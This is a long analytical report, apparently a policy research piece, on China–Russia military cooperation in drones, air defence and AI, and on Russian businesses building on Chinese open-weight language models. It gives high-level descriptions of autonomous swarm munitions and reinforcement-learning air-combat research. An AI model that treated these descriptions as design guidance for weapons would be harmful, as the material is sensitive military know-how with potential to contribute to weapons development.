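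A second leak makes forgery less likely. Kyiv Independent's *Secret visits to Moscow by China's military expose deep defense cooperation* draws on internal documents from Rostec, Russia's state arms conglomerate. It reports that a bureau of China's Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body, was secretly negotiating arms purchases in Russia in the same months of 2023. Colonel Tong Xiaofeng, the leader of the Chinese delegation in the protocol, appears to have been that bureau's deputy director.

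The Insider also used flight records to argue that the two sides kept to their timetable. In August 2023 Alexander Kotelnikov, from Russia's arms export agency Rosoboronexport, flew to Beijing with the head of Technodinamika, which makes parachutes for dropping heavy vehicles. This trip may have had nothing to do with missile defence, since Kyiv Independent found that China was negotiating to buy such parachutes that month. A flight on 17 December 2023 fits the timetable better, because Kotelnikov travelled to Beijing with Andrei Kovalev, who had led the Russian delegation in June.

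The journalists attributed the Starlink presentation to the Chinese side because its Russian text was full of errors. Those errors don't show who saw the presentation or what they thought of it, and flight records can't authenticate the slides.

The documents also do not show what happened to the air defence project after 2023. Kovalev travelled between Russia and China more than ten times up to January 2025, and a Chinese chief engineer surnamed Zhao made at least eight flights between late 2023 and June 2025. The Insider finds it hard to doubt that the project continued. That is a reasonable guess, but an arms export official like Kovalev could have had other business in China. The journalists reported no budget, prototype or test, and the only contract they mentioned, from June 2023, does not fit the protocol's timetable.

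### Combat data in exchange for Chinese AI

The presentation on loitering munitions came from Li Rong of the Academy of Military Sciences, the main research institute of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China has 160 types of loitering munition from more than 50 manufacturers but almost no combat experience with such weapons, while Russia has a great deal. Li proposed that Russia share what it had learned at the front, that China contribute AI and mass production, and that the two countries develop the next generation of autonomous swarm munitions together.

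Sources disagree about when Li made this proposal. The Insider's English text places all four presentations in Guangzhou in November 2023, while Meduza places this one at the Yekaterinburg forum in December 2024. If Meduza is right, Li spoke after Russia had displayed the V2U, when Russian interest in AI-guided drones was already public.

Such an exchange would probably be continuous. Russian units would save their drones' camera footage and record which targets the drones hit and where camouflage or jamming defeated them. Chinese engineers would use these recordings to train and test recognition software, and Chinese factories would build munitions that carried it. Russian units would then use the munitions in combat and send back new recordings. Each side would keep needing the other, because Russia could not easily retrain the software and China could not collect the data itself.

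The data would be useful to China outside the war in Ukraine because Ukrainian forces use American equipment that Taiwan also has, including Abrams tanks, HIMARS rocket launchers and Patriot air defence batteries. Footage of this equipment under real camouflage is hard to get any other way.

Russia's experience, particularly of fighting with drones, has already made it a more valuable partner, according to the China Leadership Monitor. It is less clear how much of that experience suits China. *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reports that China is particularly interested in Rubikon, a Russian centre that supports front-line drone units and directs drone development. But the institute expects China to copy only parts of what Russia does. Russia's army has adapted to a war of fixed positions, and its navy has failed to control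 the sea against Ukrainian drones, whereas an invasion of Taiwan would require both rapid movement and control of the strait. This objection applies more to Russian tactics than to Russian data, because a drone has to recognise targets such as Patriot launchers whatever tactics are used.

There is no good evidence that Russia accepted Li's offer. The Insider presents the V2U drone as an early result, but its AI module is American, and nothing published about the drone points to joint development. Chen Wang's presentation on armoured vehicles is more suggestive, because it assessed in detail how Javelin missiles, HIMARS rockets and other weapons had destroyed Russian vehicles. Russia may have supplied that information, but Chinese analysts could also have gathered much of it from the many photographs and videos of wrecked Russian vehicles online.

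Chen's speaker notes also proposed a simpler trade. Because sanctions restrict both countries' supplies, China would provide chips and electronics, and Russia would provide raw materials and components that China struggles to buy. Russia could accept this without showing China how its forces fight.

### Drones that one side built with the other's help

The Garpiya is the clearest case of Chinese specialists helping to develop a weapon for Russia's war. IEMZ Kupol, an Almaz-Antey subsidiary in Izhevsk, makes the drone. In September 2024, Reuters reported on documents in which Kupol told Russia's defence ministry that it had developed a long-range attack drone, the Garpiya-3, and flight-tested it in China with the help of local specialists. Kupol was already building another model, the Garpiya-A1, in Russia with Chinese engines and parts, and Russian forces were using it against Ukraine. The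 engines that Chinese companies shipped as "industrial refrigeration units" were for the A1.

Experts from private Chinese companies also did technical development work on drones for Kupol in Russia, according to European officials cited in a later Reuters article (Taipei Times, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of this. In April 2026, the EU sanctioned the two companies that Reuters had identified. The Insider reports that Chinese experts also advised Russia on building a factory to mass-produce attack drones.

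AI is incidental to the Garpiya. The Garpiya-A1 closely resembles Iran's Shahed-136, which can reach a fixed target by following coordinates its crew enters before launch. The case matters more because Chinese companies went beyond selling parts and contributed engineering work to a sanctioned Russian arms maker.

Russia has also helped China. The Russian company Splav, which makes the Smerch heavy multiple rocket launcher, was promoting a drone that the Smerch could fire. The rocket would carry the folded drone deep behind enemy lines within minutes and release it to search for targets. In Nextgov's *Russia Joins US in Race to Field Gun-Launched Swarmbots* (2017), Splav's chief designer said that the company had built the drone at its own expense and hoped to find customers.

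A year later Splav's parent company, Tecmash, said it was designing the drone jointly with China. Asymmetric Dialogue's *China joins Russia in development of rocket-launched reconnaissance UAV* (2018) quotes Tecmash's deputy chief executive as saying that Russia's defence ministry had agreed to the project. This is a rare public admission of joint weapons development, made four years before the "no limits" declaration.

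Maggard, an analyst at the Washington research organisation C4ADS, returned to the case in October 2026. BlackSeaNews' *Китай за сприяння Росії розробив дрони, які можна запускати з ракетних установок* (2026) summarises the findings from a *Der Spiegel* article. Splav gave technical documents to the Chinese state arms maker Norinco in 2014–2015 and again in 2022, which helped China speed up its own designs. In 2025 Norinco presented drones that its SR-5 rocket launcher can fire.

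Norinco's weapon is the Feilong-60A, or Flying Dragon. Roukoz (2026), in *Feilong‑60A, China’s rocket‑launched ‘Thinking Swarm’ for deep precision fires*, describes how it works. An SR-5 launcher can fire up to 12 in quick succession. A solid-fuel booster launches each munition, then the munition's wings unfold and an electric motor takes over. It has a range of about 100 km and searches for targets with radar and cameras. Onboard software reportedly divides the targets among the munitions by distance, target type and remaining flight time, so that several do not strike the same vehicle. Conventional rockets from the same launcher can then hit the targets the munitions have found.

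It is hard to tell how much of the Feilong-60A's design is Russian. Splav put a reconnaissance drone inside a Smerch rocket, whereas the Feilong-60A is itself a munition, launched by an attached booster, that destroys its target. Maggard argues more generally that joint research lets the two countries' arms makers check existing designs and avoid some trial and error. A drone fired from a rocket launcher has to survive violent acceleration, then unfold and start its motor in flight, so Splav's documents could have spared Norinco some failed prototypes.

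But the AI appears to be Chinese. Splav was offering its drone before modern image recognition was common in weapons, and nothing suggests that its documents covered target recognition or coordination between munitions. Russia may therefore have helped China build the weapon without contributing to its AI. Roukoz describes the Feilong-60A as already in service in large numbers but relies on Chinese media and industry sources for information about its autonomy, so its performance remains a manufacturer's claim.

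### A command system for Chinese paratroopers

Russia has also sold military software to China, even though it lags far behind in AI. In 2019 the two countries signed a contract worth about $36 million, code-named Sword, for a system to automate the command of China's airborne troops. A Russian institute, NIISSU, was to develop software and hardware that would combine battlefield data from several sources. According to the Kyiv Independent, the system was due by the end of 2022, but the pandemic, bureaucracy on both sides and NIISSU's money problems delayed the work, and China was dissatisfied. The project was still unfinished in the first half of 2025. The leaked documents end in May of that year, so the outcome is unknown.

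China probably wanted Russia's experience more than its programming. Russia has long trained to drop whole units with their armoured vehicles and to command them on the ground. Combining reports from scattered units into one picture does not require software that learns from data, so AI was probably incidental.

China kept buying despite the delays. In April 2022, a little over a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Beijing asked for weapons and vehicles for its paratroopers. A leaked draft contract worth about $585 million lists 37 infantry fighting vehicles, 11 armoured personnel carriers, 11 anti-tank guns, four command vehicles, parachute systems and ammunition. According to a Russian note from April 2025, the contract was signed on 15 October 2024. Russia could not complete the deliveries before 2027. Other documents refer to a November 2023 contract for Il-78 aircraft that can refuel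 other planes and drop vehicles.

In *China–Russia military cooperation targeting Taiwan could link the European and Asia–Pacific theaters*, Soong regards the plan to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion as a step beyond the two countries' earlier cooperation. The deal is important for Taiwan, but it involves conventional weapons and is not evidence of cooperation on AI.

### Secret training courses

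On 2 July 2025, senior Russian and Chinese officers signed an agreement in Beijing to train about 200 Russian soldiers in China and hundreds of Chinese soldiers in Russia. Reuters reviewed the text, which banned media coverage and barred both sides from telling third parties. According to Taipei Times, three European intelligence agencies said about 200 Russians trained in China in late 2025. Many were instructors who could teach others when they returned.

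Internal Russian reports describe four of the courses:

- In Shijiazhuang, about 50 soldiers practised firing mortars at targets that drones had located.
- At an air defence facility, apparently in Zhengzhou, soldiers learned to stop drones with jamming rifles, nets and other drones.
- In Yibin, they used flight simulators and trained with several types of first-person-view drone, which the pilot flies through the drone's own camera.
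- At a military engineering university, they studied explosives, mine clearance and improvised bombs.

None of these courses was about AI, but they show that practical know-how goes in both directions. Although China lacks combat experience, it has good simulators and a huge drone industry, and it can train soldiers away from the fighting.

The evidence for the training is strong for this subject. It includes a signed agreement, reports written afterwards, and photographs of uniformed Chinese instructors teaching Russian soldiers. Arab News' *China training Russian troops for Ukraine combat* (2026) reports that the German newspaper *Die Welt* also saw secret documents about the training. In June the EU's top diplomat said the bloc had verified reports that China had trained hundreds of Russian soldiers.

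It is less certain what the soldiers did next. One intelligence agency said it had confirmed that a handful later took part in drone operations in occupied Crimea and Zaporizhzhia, and thought it highly probable that many others had gone to Ukraine. Reuters found the names in a Russian military document but could not confirm that these men had fought. China's foreign ministry did not address the training directly and said China had always been objective and impartial.

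Chinese troops have gone to Russia for training since at least 2024. According to ISW, The Economist reported in July 2026 that some had trained in drone warfare and urban combat near Volgograd, at a complex belonging to a Russian army with long experience in Ukraine. The report relied on anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence reports, so it is weaker than the account about Russians in China. If it is accurate, China is already getting some of Russia's combat experience without the data exchange that Li proposed. Soldiers can learn how Russian units fly drones under jamming, but China would still need the recordings themselves for recognition software.

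### How far each project has got

AI is central only to the swarm proposal, which may never have gone beyond a presentation, and the Feilong-60A, which is a Chinese weapon. In the table, "contracted" means there is evidence of a signed contract, even if the contract itself has not become public.

| Case | Furthest known stage | Direction of flow | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm of loitering munitions | Proposed, 2023 or 2024 | Russian combat data to China; Chinese AI and mass production to Russia | Central |
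| Armoured vehicle | Proposed, 2023 | Both ways | Incidental, though AI would control its active protection |
| Campaign against Starlink | Proposed, 2023 | Both ways | Incidental |
| Joint aviation laboratories | Proposed, 2023 | Both ways, with China offering technology to Russia | Incidental |
| Air and missile defence system | Proposed, with a signed protocol and contract talks planned for late 2023 | Both ways, probably more from Russia to China | Incidental |
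| Command system for paratroopers ("Sword") | Contracted in 2019, unfinished in early 2025 | Russia to China | Probably incidental |
| Airborne vehicles and aircraft | Contracted, 2023–2024 | Russia to China | Incidental |
| Garpiya-3 drone | Tested in China by 2024 | China to Russia | Incidental |
| Garpiya-A1 drone | Fielded | China to Russia | Incidental |
| Rocket-launched drones | Feilong-60A reportedly fielded by China | Russia to China | Central to the Feilong-60A, incidental to Russia's contribution |
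| Troop training | Carried out by late 2025 | Both ways | Incidental |

### Why the air defence project stands out

The air defence project is the strongest sign that Russia now shares technology it once kept to itself. Pavel Luzin of the Saratoga Foundation, an American non-profit, told The Insider that this technology was the "holy of holies", which neither Russia nor the Soviet Union had ever wanted to share.

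The protocol sets higher targets for the system than the negotiators had set at an earlier meeting. The system should stop ballistic missiles with ranges of up to 4,000 km, up from 3,500 km. It should hit targets that swerve with a sideways acceleration of 25 times the force of gravity, up from 20, and hypersonic missiles at altitudes of up to 40 km, up from 30. Hypersonic missiles are hard to stop because they change course at great speed, so a defender cannot simply calculate where they will be and aim there. The Insider judges that such a system would outperform everything Russia has in service, including its newest system, the S-500.

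In the first phase, the two countries would research the main technologies together and build prototypes to test them. The work would cover missile design, automated missile control, and joint command of ground, air and electronic warfare units. The two countries also planned a parallel project on how to design and evaluate such systems. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute in London expects that the system would enter service around 2030. He thinks it is meant to intercept weapons like the US Army's new hypersonic missile early in flight, although the protocol describes intercepting missiles as they near their targets.

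Luzin's description needs some qualification, because Russia had already sold China the S-300 and S-400 air-defence systems. In October 2019 Putin also said publicly that Russia was helping China build an early-warning system against missile attack, another technology that few countries share. It would be new, however, for Russia to design its next generation of air defences with China instead of selling China a finished product.

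Joint design would give China much more than a purchase does. A buyer can take a system apart to learn how it was built, but a design partner also learns why the engineers made their choices, which alternatives failed and what kinds of attack worry them most. The Russian delegation included Pavel Sozinov, Almaz-Antey's chief designer, who oversees the whole line from the S-300 to the S-500. The Chinese visitors also went to the institute that developed the radar of the Su-57, Russia's most advanced fighter. If the two countries ever fell out again, China would understand Russia's defences far better than it did after buying the S-400.

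Russia may be taking this risk because it increasingly depends on China, a dependence that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission regards as a source of leverage for Beijing. But the two sides had already met at least once before June 2023 to set performance targets, and it is unclear whether they began work before or after Russia invaded Ukraine. Splav's first documents went to China in 2014–2015 and the Sword contract dates from 2019, so Russia was willing to share some military designs well before it needed Chinese parts to keep fighting.

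Russia's openness about air defence is also weak evidence that China would share military AI. China has the better AI, so sharing it would mean giving away an advantage. In the air defence talks, Russia brought its chief designer to negotiate with Chinese engineers. By contrast, the only known Chinese offer of military AI is Li Rong's presentation, and Li came from a research institute that may have had no authority to make such an offer for Beijing.

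## How much joint AI research do they do, and how close is it to weapons?

Chinese and Russian researchers write few AI papers together, although official announcements promise much more cooperation. Until at least 2019, both wrote far more with Americans. Their joint work on drones has grown several-fold since 2022, and Chinese defence laboratories have funded some of it. The papers closest to weapons deal with air combat and with drones that track a target in formation, but they describe software for steering drones, not a finished weapon.

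### What the governments have promised

China and Russia were promising to cooperate on AI before the current round of announcements. They declared 2020 and 2021 years of scientific and technological cooperation, with a focus on AI, biotechnology and robotics.

Around New Year 2025, Putin instructed the Russian government and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the developer of GigaChat, to cooperate further with China on AI research. His instruction did not commit China to anything. In early 2025, just after DeepSeek became famous, Sberbank announced plans for joint AI projects with China. Balazs (2025) writes in *China-Russia Dual-Use Technology Cooperation* that such projects have no declared military use, although both governments acknowledge that AI can serve military purposes.

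On 20 May 2026, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement in Beijing pledging closer cooperation on AI and the digital economy (MLex, *China, Russia pledge closer AI, cybersecurity ties during Putin Visit*, 2026). The two countries will explore joint software projects and work together more on open-source technology, according to The Record's *Xi and Putin pledge closer cooperation on AI, cyberspace and satellite systems*. Russia also welcomed China's plan for a global AI cooperation organisation, and both sides objected to countries using AI "as a geopolitical tool" to preserve their technological dominance.

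Most of this is diplomacy, and The Record mentions no money or staff for AI research. The leaders were more specific about satellite navigation, where they want Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou to work better together. The visit's most concrete AI result was an agreement between two universities to open a joint laboratory.

Two months later, Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank, said that talks with China had reached the stage of concrete projects. He also chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, a Russian industry group. AI Alliance's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026) summarises an interview he gave at an AI conference in China. The two sides are developing joint degree programmes for AI engineers and aligning their standards for the security and accountability of AI systems. They also want to jointly develop technology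 for cybersecurity and smart cities.

The summary gives no budget, start date or partner university. Cybersecurity is the most relevant of these subjects to military AI, because people who can find weaknesses in their own networks can also find them in an enemy's. But Vedyakhin did not present it as military work. He also said restrictions on access to Chinese models showed Russian companies were right to build their own from scratch. Sberbank apparently wants to train engineers with China without depending on Chinese models.

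Prime ministers Li Qiang and Mikhail Mishustin met in St Petersburg on 21 October 2026. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) reports that they agreed to foster "new drivers of development" in AI, biotechnology and the digital economy. The key areas of cooperation that the Chinese foreign ministry listed afterwards included energy, aerospace and finance, but not AI. The prime ministers also heard reports from several joint committees. None was devoted to AI, though one may cover it as part of a broader remit. The article reports no AI project or budget.

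The two countries have done better in quantum communication, which makes messages very hard to intercept. According to Balazs, Russian and Chinese scientists used a Chinese satellite to send two encrypted images over 3,800 km in December 2023. None of the AI announcements has come with a comparable result.

### How many papers they write together

*Headline or Trend Line?* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides the best baseline for actual research. It examined whether Chinese and Russian researchers and investors were doing what their governments had announced. It counted the English-language AI papers that researchers from the two countries wrote together between 2010 and 2019, and added up private AI investment between the countries from 2016.

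CSET found 296 joint AI papers by Chinese and Russian researchers in ten years, about 2 percent of Russia's AI papers and less than 0.1 percent of China's. Researchers in both countries worked much more with Americans. American and Chinese researchers wrote nearly 129 times as many AI papers together as Chinese and Russian researchers did, and 52 times as many as American and Russian researchers did. These ratios imply that Russians wrote about two and a half times as many AI papers with Americans as with Chinese colleagues.

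The table shows the ratios as approximate numbers of papers. It also includes a newer count, from Maggard's 2026 report for C4ADS, of papers on drones and other unmanned systems.

| Partners and subject | Period | Joint papers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, AI | 2010–2019 | About 38,000 | About 3,800 |
| United States and Russia, AI | 2010–2019 | About 730 | About 73 |
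| China and Russia, AI | 2010–2019 | 296 | About 30 |
| China and Russia, unmanned systems | 2009–2021 | 36 | About 3 |
| China and Russia, unmanned systems | 2022–2026 | 86 | About 17 |

Chinese and Russian researchers published few joint AI papers in 2010 but 14 times as many in 2019, with the steepest rise after 2016. But AI research was expanding worldwide as computers became faster and large datasets became available, and CSET thinks the joint papers followed that trend. The growth is therefore weak evidence that the two countries were becoming special partners.

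Investment is also modest. CSET found 12 deals worth $879 million between 2016 and 2019, and five more of undisclosed value. Of that total, $517 million came in 2017, when American investment in Chinese AI was $13 billion. Most of the money between China and Russia came from Russian investors, who put it into Chinese e-commerce, self-driving and medical companies. Chinese investors in Russia preferred internet services, telecommunications, robotics and facial recognition.

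CSET's figures leave out papers in Chinese or Russian and anything that the researchers' employers kept secret. They also end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which changed the sanctions on Russian institutions and the reasons for working with China.

Maggard's count covers the years since the invasion, but only for joint papers on unmanned systems, a field that matters to both armed forces. These rose from about three a year to about 17, according to *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones* (Yurchenko, 2026). The increase may partly reflect a worldwide surge of interest in drones, which the count does not separate out.

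Maggard's figures are not a continuation of CSET's, because a paper about drones need not involve AI and most AI papers are not about drones. Neither count shows how many AI papers China and Russia write together now, or how that compares with their current work with the West. If Russian researchers have lost Western partners since 2022, China's share of Russia's foreign collaboration will have risen even without any increase in joint work with China.

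The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service is more confident that cooperation has grown. *China and Russia*, a chapter in its 2026 annual report, states that joint research and development has "intensified markedly" because of Western sanctions and the embargo on military technology. The fields it lists include AI, satellite communications, stealth technology and robotics.

The chapter contains no figures, projects or names to support this claim. The increase in drone papers is consistent with it, but the agency may have meant secret work that would never appear in a journal. AI could also be a small part of what the agency meant. Estonia borders Russia, so its intelligence service has good reason both to follow the subject closely and to warn its allies about it.

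According to the same chapter, institutes close to both governments recognise that either country might make a deal with the United States behind the other's back. China has responded by arranging many closed-door consultations since early 2025. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service still thinks that both governments expect to gain more from each other than from the United States, so some mistrust need not stop them from doing research together.

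### What the joint laboratories work on

American sanctions led the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to look for new partners in Russia. In 2020 it set up one of the earlier joint laboratories, working on AI with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. Balazs counts this among the projects with no stated military use. Huawei's motives were commercial as well as political, since it needed researchers and customers that the United States could not easily take away.

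The laboratory agreed during Putin's May 2026 visit is between Skoltech, a technology university in Moscow, and Qingdao University of Science and Technology. Its full name is the International Joint Laboratory of AI for Industry, and Skoltech (2026) describes four areas of research:

- Dianhui Wang, the laboratory's Chinese co-head, has proposed a type of neural network that sets many of its internal connections at random. This makes training faster, and the laboratory will develop the theory behind it.
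- Another group will work on computing systems that make decisions by themselves in complicated industrial settings, partly on the machine and partly in a remote data centre.
- Chemists will use AI to control reactions in the production of synthetic rubber and to detect faults before they become dangerous.
- Engineers will build digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real machines, to manage equipment from installation to retirement.

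Ivan Tyukin of Skoltech and Wang run the laboratory, which has a site at each university. Its funding is less certain, because the universities plan to apply jointly for grants and industrial contracts. They also intend to exchange students and staff, start joint courses and patent their results.

Some of this research could have military uses. Software that makes decisions on a machine without relying on a data centre would be useful on a drone that has lost its radio link, and methods for detecting faults in a chemical plant might also work on an engine. But the stated purpose is civilian, and synthetic rubber is an unlikely subject for weapons research. The steering committee also includes researchers from Canada and Norway, both NATO members, which would make military work harder to hide.

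An educational partnership between two aerospace universities is closer to the arms industry. In June 2025 the Chinese government approved a joint institute of the Moscow Aviation Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The United States and the EU have sanctioned the Moscow university, and the United States and Japan restrict exports to the Chinese one, which has links to the armed forces. The institute will teach students, who may later design weapons or work for airlines.

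Maggard argues that such contacts matter in the long run because people who have studied or published together may go on to run research programmes. These networks could then turn occasional projects into lasting partnerships between the two arms industries. This forecast depends on the students' careers and will take years to test. The joint aviation laboratories that a Chinese specialist proposed at the secret military forums would have a more direct link to weapons, if anyone built them.

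### Two researchers and the drone papers

Maggard traced academic links by looking for papers co-written by specialists connected to China's state arms companies and staff and students of Russian universities that serve the arms industry. Academic papers usually name each author's institution and often the research funder, so an analyst can check these organisations against sanctions lists and follow the same authors from one paper to the next. Maggard used this method in two case studies on the automation of unmanned systems, centred on Evgeny Neretin and Ning Tang.

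Neretin heads a department at the Moscow Aviation Institute. According to Yurchenko, he has written several papers with researchers tied to Chinese defence laboratories, which also funded the work. The funding is the strongest evidence of a military purpose, because it shows that Chinese defence institutions thought the research worth paying for.

The collaboration began before the invasion of Ukraine. *UAV Maneuvering Target Tracking based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated drone trained to follow a moving target while staying within a set range of it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and over many attempts increasingly chooses the actions that score well. The four researchers came from Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Moscow Aviation Institute, the two universities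 that later founded the joint institute.

A later paper, *Autonomous air combat decision-making of UAV based on parallel self-play reinforcement learning* (2023), is much more openly about combat. In it, Li, Huang and colleagues simulated a fight between two drones armed with missiles. They defined the areas in which a missile could hit its target, then trained a program to choose manoeuvres using a method called Soft Actor-Critic. One neural network, the actor, picks the next manoeuvre, and another, the critic, estimates how well the fight is likely to go after it. The method also rewards the actor for varying its choices, so that it does not settle too early on a single tactic.

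A program trained against one kind of opponent may fail against another. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues had the program fight itself in several simulated battles at once and pooled what it learned. In their simulations, it handled unfamiliar situations much better than a program trained in separate battles. They also analysed mathematically whether a drone controlled by the network would remain stable.

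The work most relevant to swarms deals with several drones following one target. *Multi-UAV Trajectory Planning during Cooperative Tracking Based on a Fusion Algorithm*, by Li, Song and colleagues, combines two techniques. In model predictive control, a computer forecasts how the drones and the target will move over a short period and calculates the best steering commands. It carries out only the first of these, then takes new measurements and plans again. Standoff tracking keeps the drones at a set distance from the target. Together, the techniques are meant to hold the formation and reduce the risk of losing sight of the target.

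Yurchenko calls this kind of research a likely building block for drone swarms. That is reasonable, since the drones in a swarm have to coordinate their flight paths. But neither technique requires learning from data, so the research is only loosely military AI. A swarm would also need software to recognise targets and divide them among the drones, as well as radio links that resist jamming.

The air combat program is even further from use in Ukraine. A simulator can give a program the exact positions of both aircraft, whereas a real drone has to estimate them from imperfect sensors while an enemy tries to deceive it. Air combat with missiles also calls for large, fast drones, which have little in common with the cheap strike drones that Russia launches in large numbers. The V2U's reported recognition software is also for a different task than air combat.

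Chinese researchers seem to have led this work. The air combat paper and the formation paper each have seven authors, and Neretin is the only one on either paper with a Russian name. Bo Li, a Chinese researcher, co-wrote both papers and the 2021 one, so all three may come from one working relationship between a Chinese group and a professor in Moscow. If a few such relationships account for many of the 86 joint papers on unmanned systems, fewer laboratories in the two countries work together than the total suggests.

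### What co-authorship can prove

A joint paper is good evidence that its authors were in contact and shared an interest at the time. If it names a defence laboratory as its funder, it also shows that a military institution wanted the research done. It does not show whether a foreign partner supplied a central idea or only commented on a draft, or whether anyone installed the resulting software on a drone.

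The air combat paper is public, and other scholars have cited it 43 times. American or Ukrainian engineers can read it as easily as Russian ones, so Russia gained no exclusive access to the published method. The partners could have privately shared the code, the simulator, the failed attempts and the experience of making the method work. Regular collaborators often exchange such things, but the papers cannot prove that these ones did.

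The number of joint papers may also understate military cooperation between the two countries. Both governments would keep the most sensitive work secret, and researchers who fear sanctions have a reason to leave a foreign partner's name off a paper. Russian scientists also have reason to be cautious because Russia has prosecuted some of them over their contacts with China.

Shipping records can show a more direct link to an arms company than a list of authors. Russia's Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute tested scale models of Chinese aircraft in its wind tunnels and returned them with the test data to Norinco, a weapons manufacturer that was expanding into military drones at the time. Yurchenko reports that this happened at least nine times between 2022 and 2024. However, wind-tunnel tests only help with an aircraft's shape, not its AI.

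In February 2026 the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) found only limited evidence that China and Russia were openly developing advanced weapons together or building them under licence. It considered the Garpiya drone the main sign of closer collaboration (T2COM, 2026). Maggard's report, published eight months later, adds that Neretin's papers had defence funding, which links the joint research to the Chinese military. Showing that the research had led to a weapon would take more direct evidence, such as a contract to adapt the software for a particular drone, a record of flight tests, or matching code in a drone that Ukraine has recovered.

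## Which Chinese AI models does Russia already use?

Russian companies use Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi, often through Russian cloud platforms. The developers publish the weights of many of these models, so Russia got them without Beijing deciding to provide them. Russian programmers also adapt open-weight models for military use, and Russian military hackers have used a version of Qwen over the internet. But access to the weights doesn't give Russia the chips it needs to run the largest models for many people or to train their successors.

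### What Russian businesses use

In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant published figures from three cloud platforms that rent AI models to businesses, including Yandex AI Studio, which belongs to the Russian internet company Yandex. Yandex's own models processed 54 percent of the platform's tokens in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek processed 21.2 percent and 13.5 percent, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI, processed 7.5 percent. Chinese models therefore handled at least a third of the platform's traffic, even though Yandex offers its own.

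Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A model's share of tokens therefore measures how much of the text passes through it, but not how many customers chose it, what they paid or how important the work was. A company that automatically summarises thousands of documents can use more tokens than hundreds of employees who ask an occasional question.

The measure also exaggerates the use of models that were not designed for Russian. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper by an AI team at the Russian bank T-Bank, reports that Qwen3 splits the average word in Russian Wikipedia into 3.12 tokens, while the bank's own model needs 2.38. The same Russian document would therefore count for about 30 percent more on Qwen3 than on the bank's model. This difference may explain part of Qwen's share on Yandex's platform, but it is too small to explain most of that share.

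Growth has been fast on all three platforms. Use of Chinese models on Yandex AI Studio rose more than fivefold in a year. Customers of MTS's cloud used about 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Qwen was the most popular, followed by GLM and Kimi. The figures for these three models add up to more than 400 billion, so the total is approximate. Cloud.ru reported an 18-fold increase for all its models in less than eight months and said much of the demand was for Chinese ones.

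These companies sell AI services and benefit from reporting rapid growth. But their figures leave out models that customers download and run on their own computers, so total Russian use of Chinese models is probably higher.

Customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, nearly as good as American ones and easier to pay for under sanctions. The models can also run on computers inside Russia, so neither their developers nor Beijing's proposed export rules can cut off access to them. Even so, ComNews' *Российские компании массово перешли на китайские LLM* (2026) reports growing concern in Russia about technological dependence and the shortage of computing capacity.

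Consumers rely more on a Russian product, Yandex's Alisa. In early 2026, Alisa had 67 percent of users, DeepSeek 29 percent and ChatGPT 7 percent, according to data from the mobile operator Beeline reported in www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some people use several services. DeepSeek hosts its own chatbot, so it could withdraw access from the people who use it.

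Russia is one of many beneficiaries of China's open releases. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes publication as a way to win users worldwide, whose work then helps improve the models. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen by March 2026. Chinese companies would have good reason to publish their weights even if Russians did not use them.

### How T-Bank built a Russian model on Qwen

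T-Bank, formerly called Tinkoff, has built its language models on Qwen since 2024. The bank says this saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training a model from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

For T-pro 2.0, the engineers started with the published weights of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, as the individual weights are called. They adapted it in four steps:

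1. They replaced 34,000 rarely used tokens in Qwen's vocabulary with pieces of words in the Cyrillic alphabet.
2. They trained the model on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, about half of them in Russian. A larger Qwen model had rewritten the answers.
3. They trained it further on about 500,000 selected examples. Larger Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote several candidate answers to each instruction, and a scoring program helped to choose among them. The training in this step took nine hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips.
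4. They had the model answer 100,000 instructions 16 times each, then trained it to prefer its best answer to its worst.

T-pro 2.0 therefore started from a Chinese model, and Chinese models generated most of the answers it learned from. The extra training improved its Russian much more than its reasoning. On MERA, a set of Russian-language tests, T-pro 2.0 scored 0.66 and the original Qwen model 0.58. On a Russian translation of a difficult American mathematics competition, T-pro 2.0 scored 0.704 and Qwen 0.706.

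Sberbank's GigaChat 2 Max scored only 0.10 on the same mathematics test. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because T-pro 2.0 can work through a problem at length before answering and older models could not; OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.09. Still, starting from Qwen gave T-Bank a model that could solve hard mathematics problems without the bank having to develop that ability itself.

Other Russian models may rely less on Chinese ones, though the Russia Program cites reports that some models from Yandex and Sberbank are also Chinese models with additional training. GigaChat's developers, who publish as ai-sage, say that GigaChat 3 was "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but that they trained it from scratch on their own data. T-Bank's paper describes YandexGPT-5-Lite, one of Yandex's smaller models, as fully trained by Yandex.

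The files of an earlier Sberbank model, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, include code for DeepSeek's architecture. This shows that Sberbank borrowed a design, which is consistent with its account. Engineers still have to train a model built on a borrowed design. The file names are not evidence that Sberbank also copied DeepSeek's weights, which would have given it the results of DeepSeek's training.

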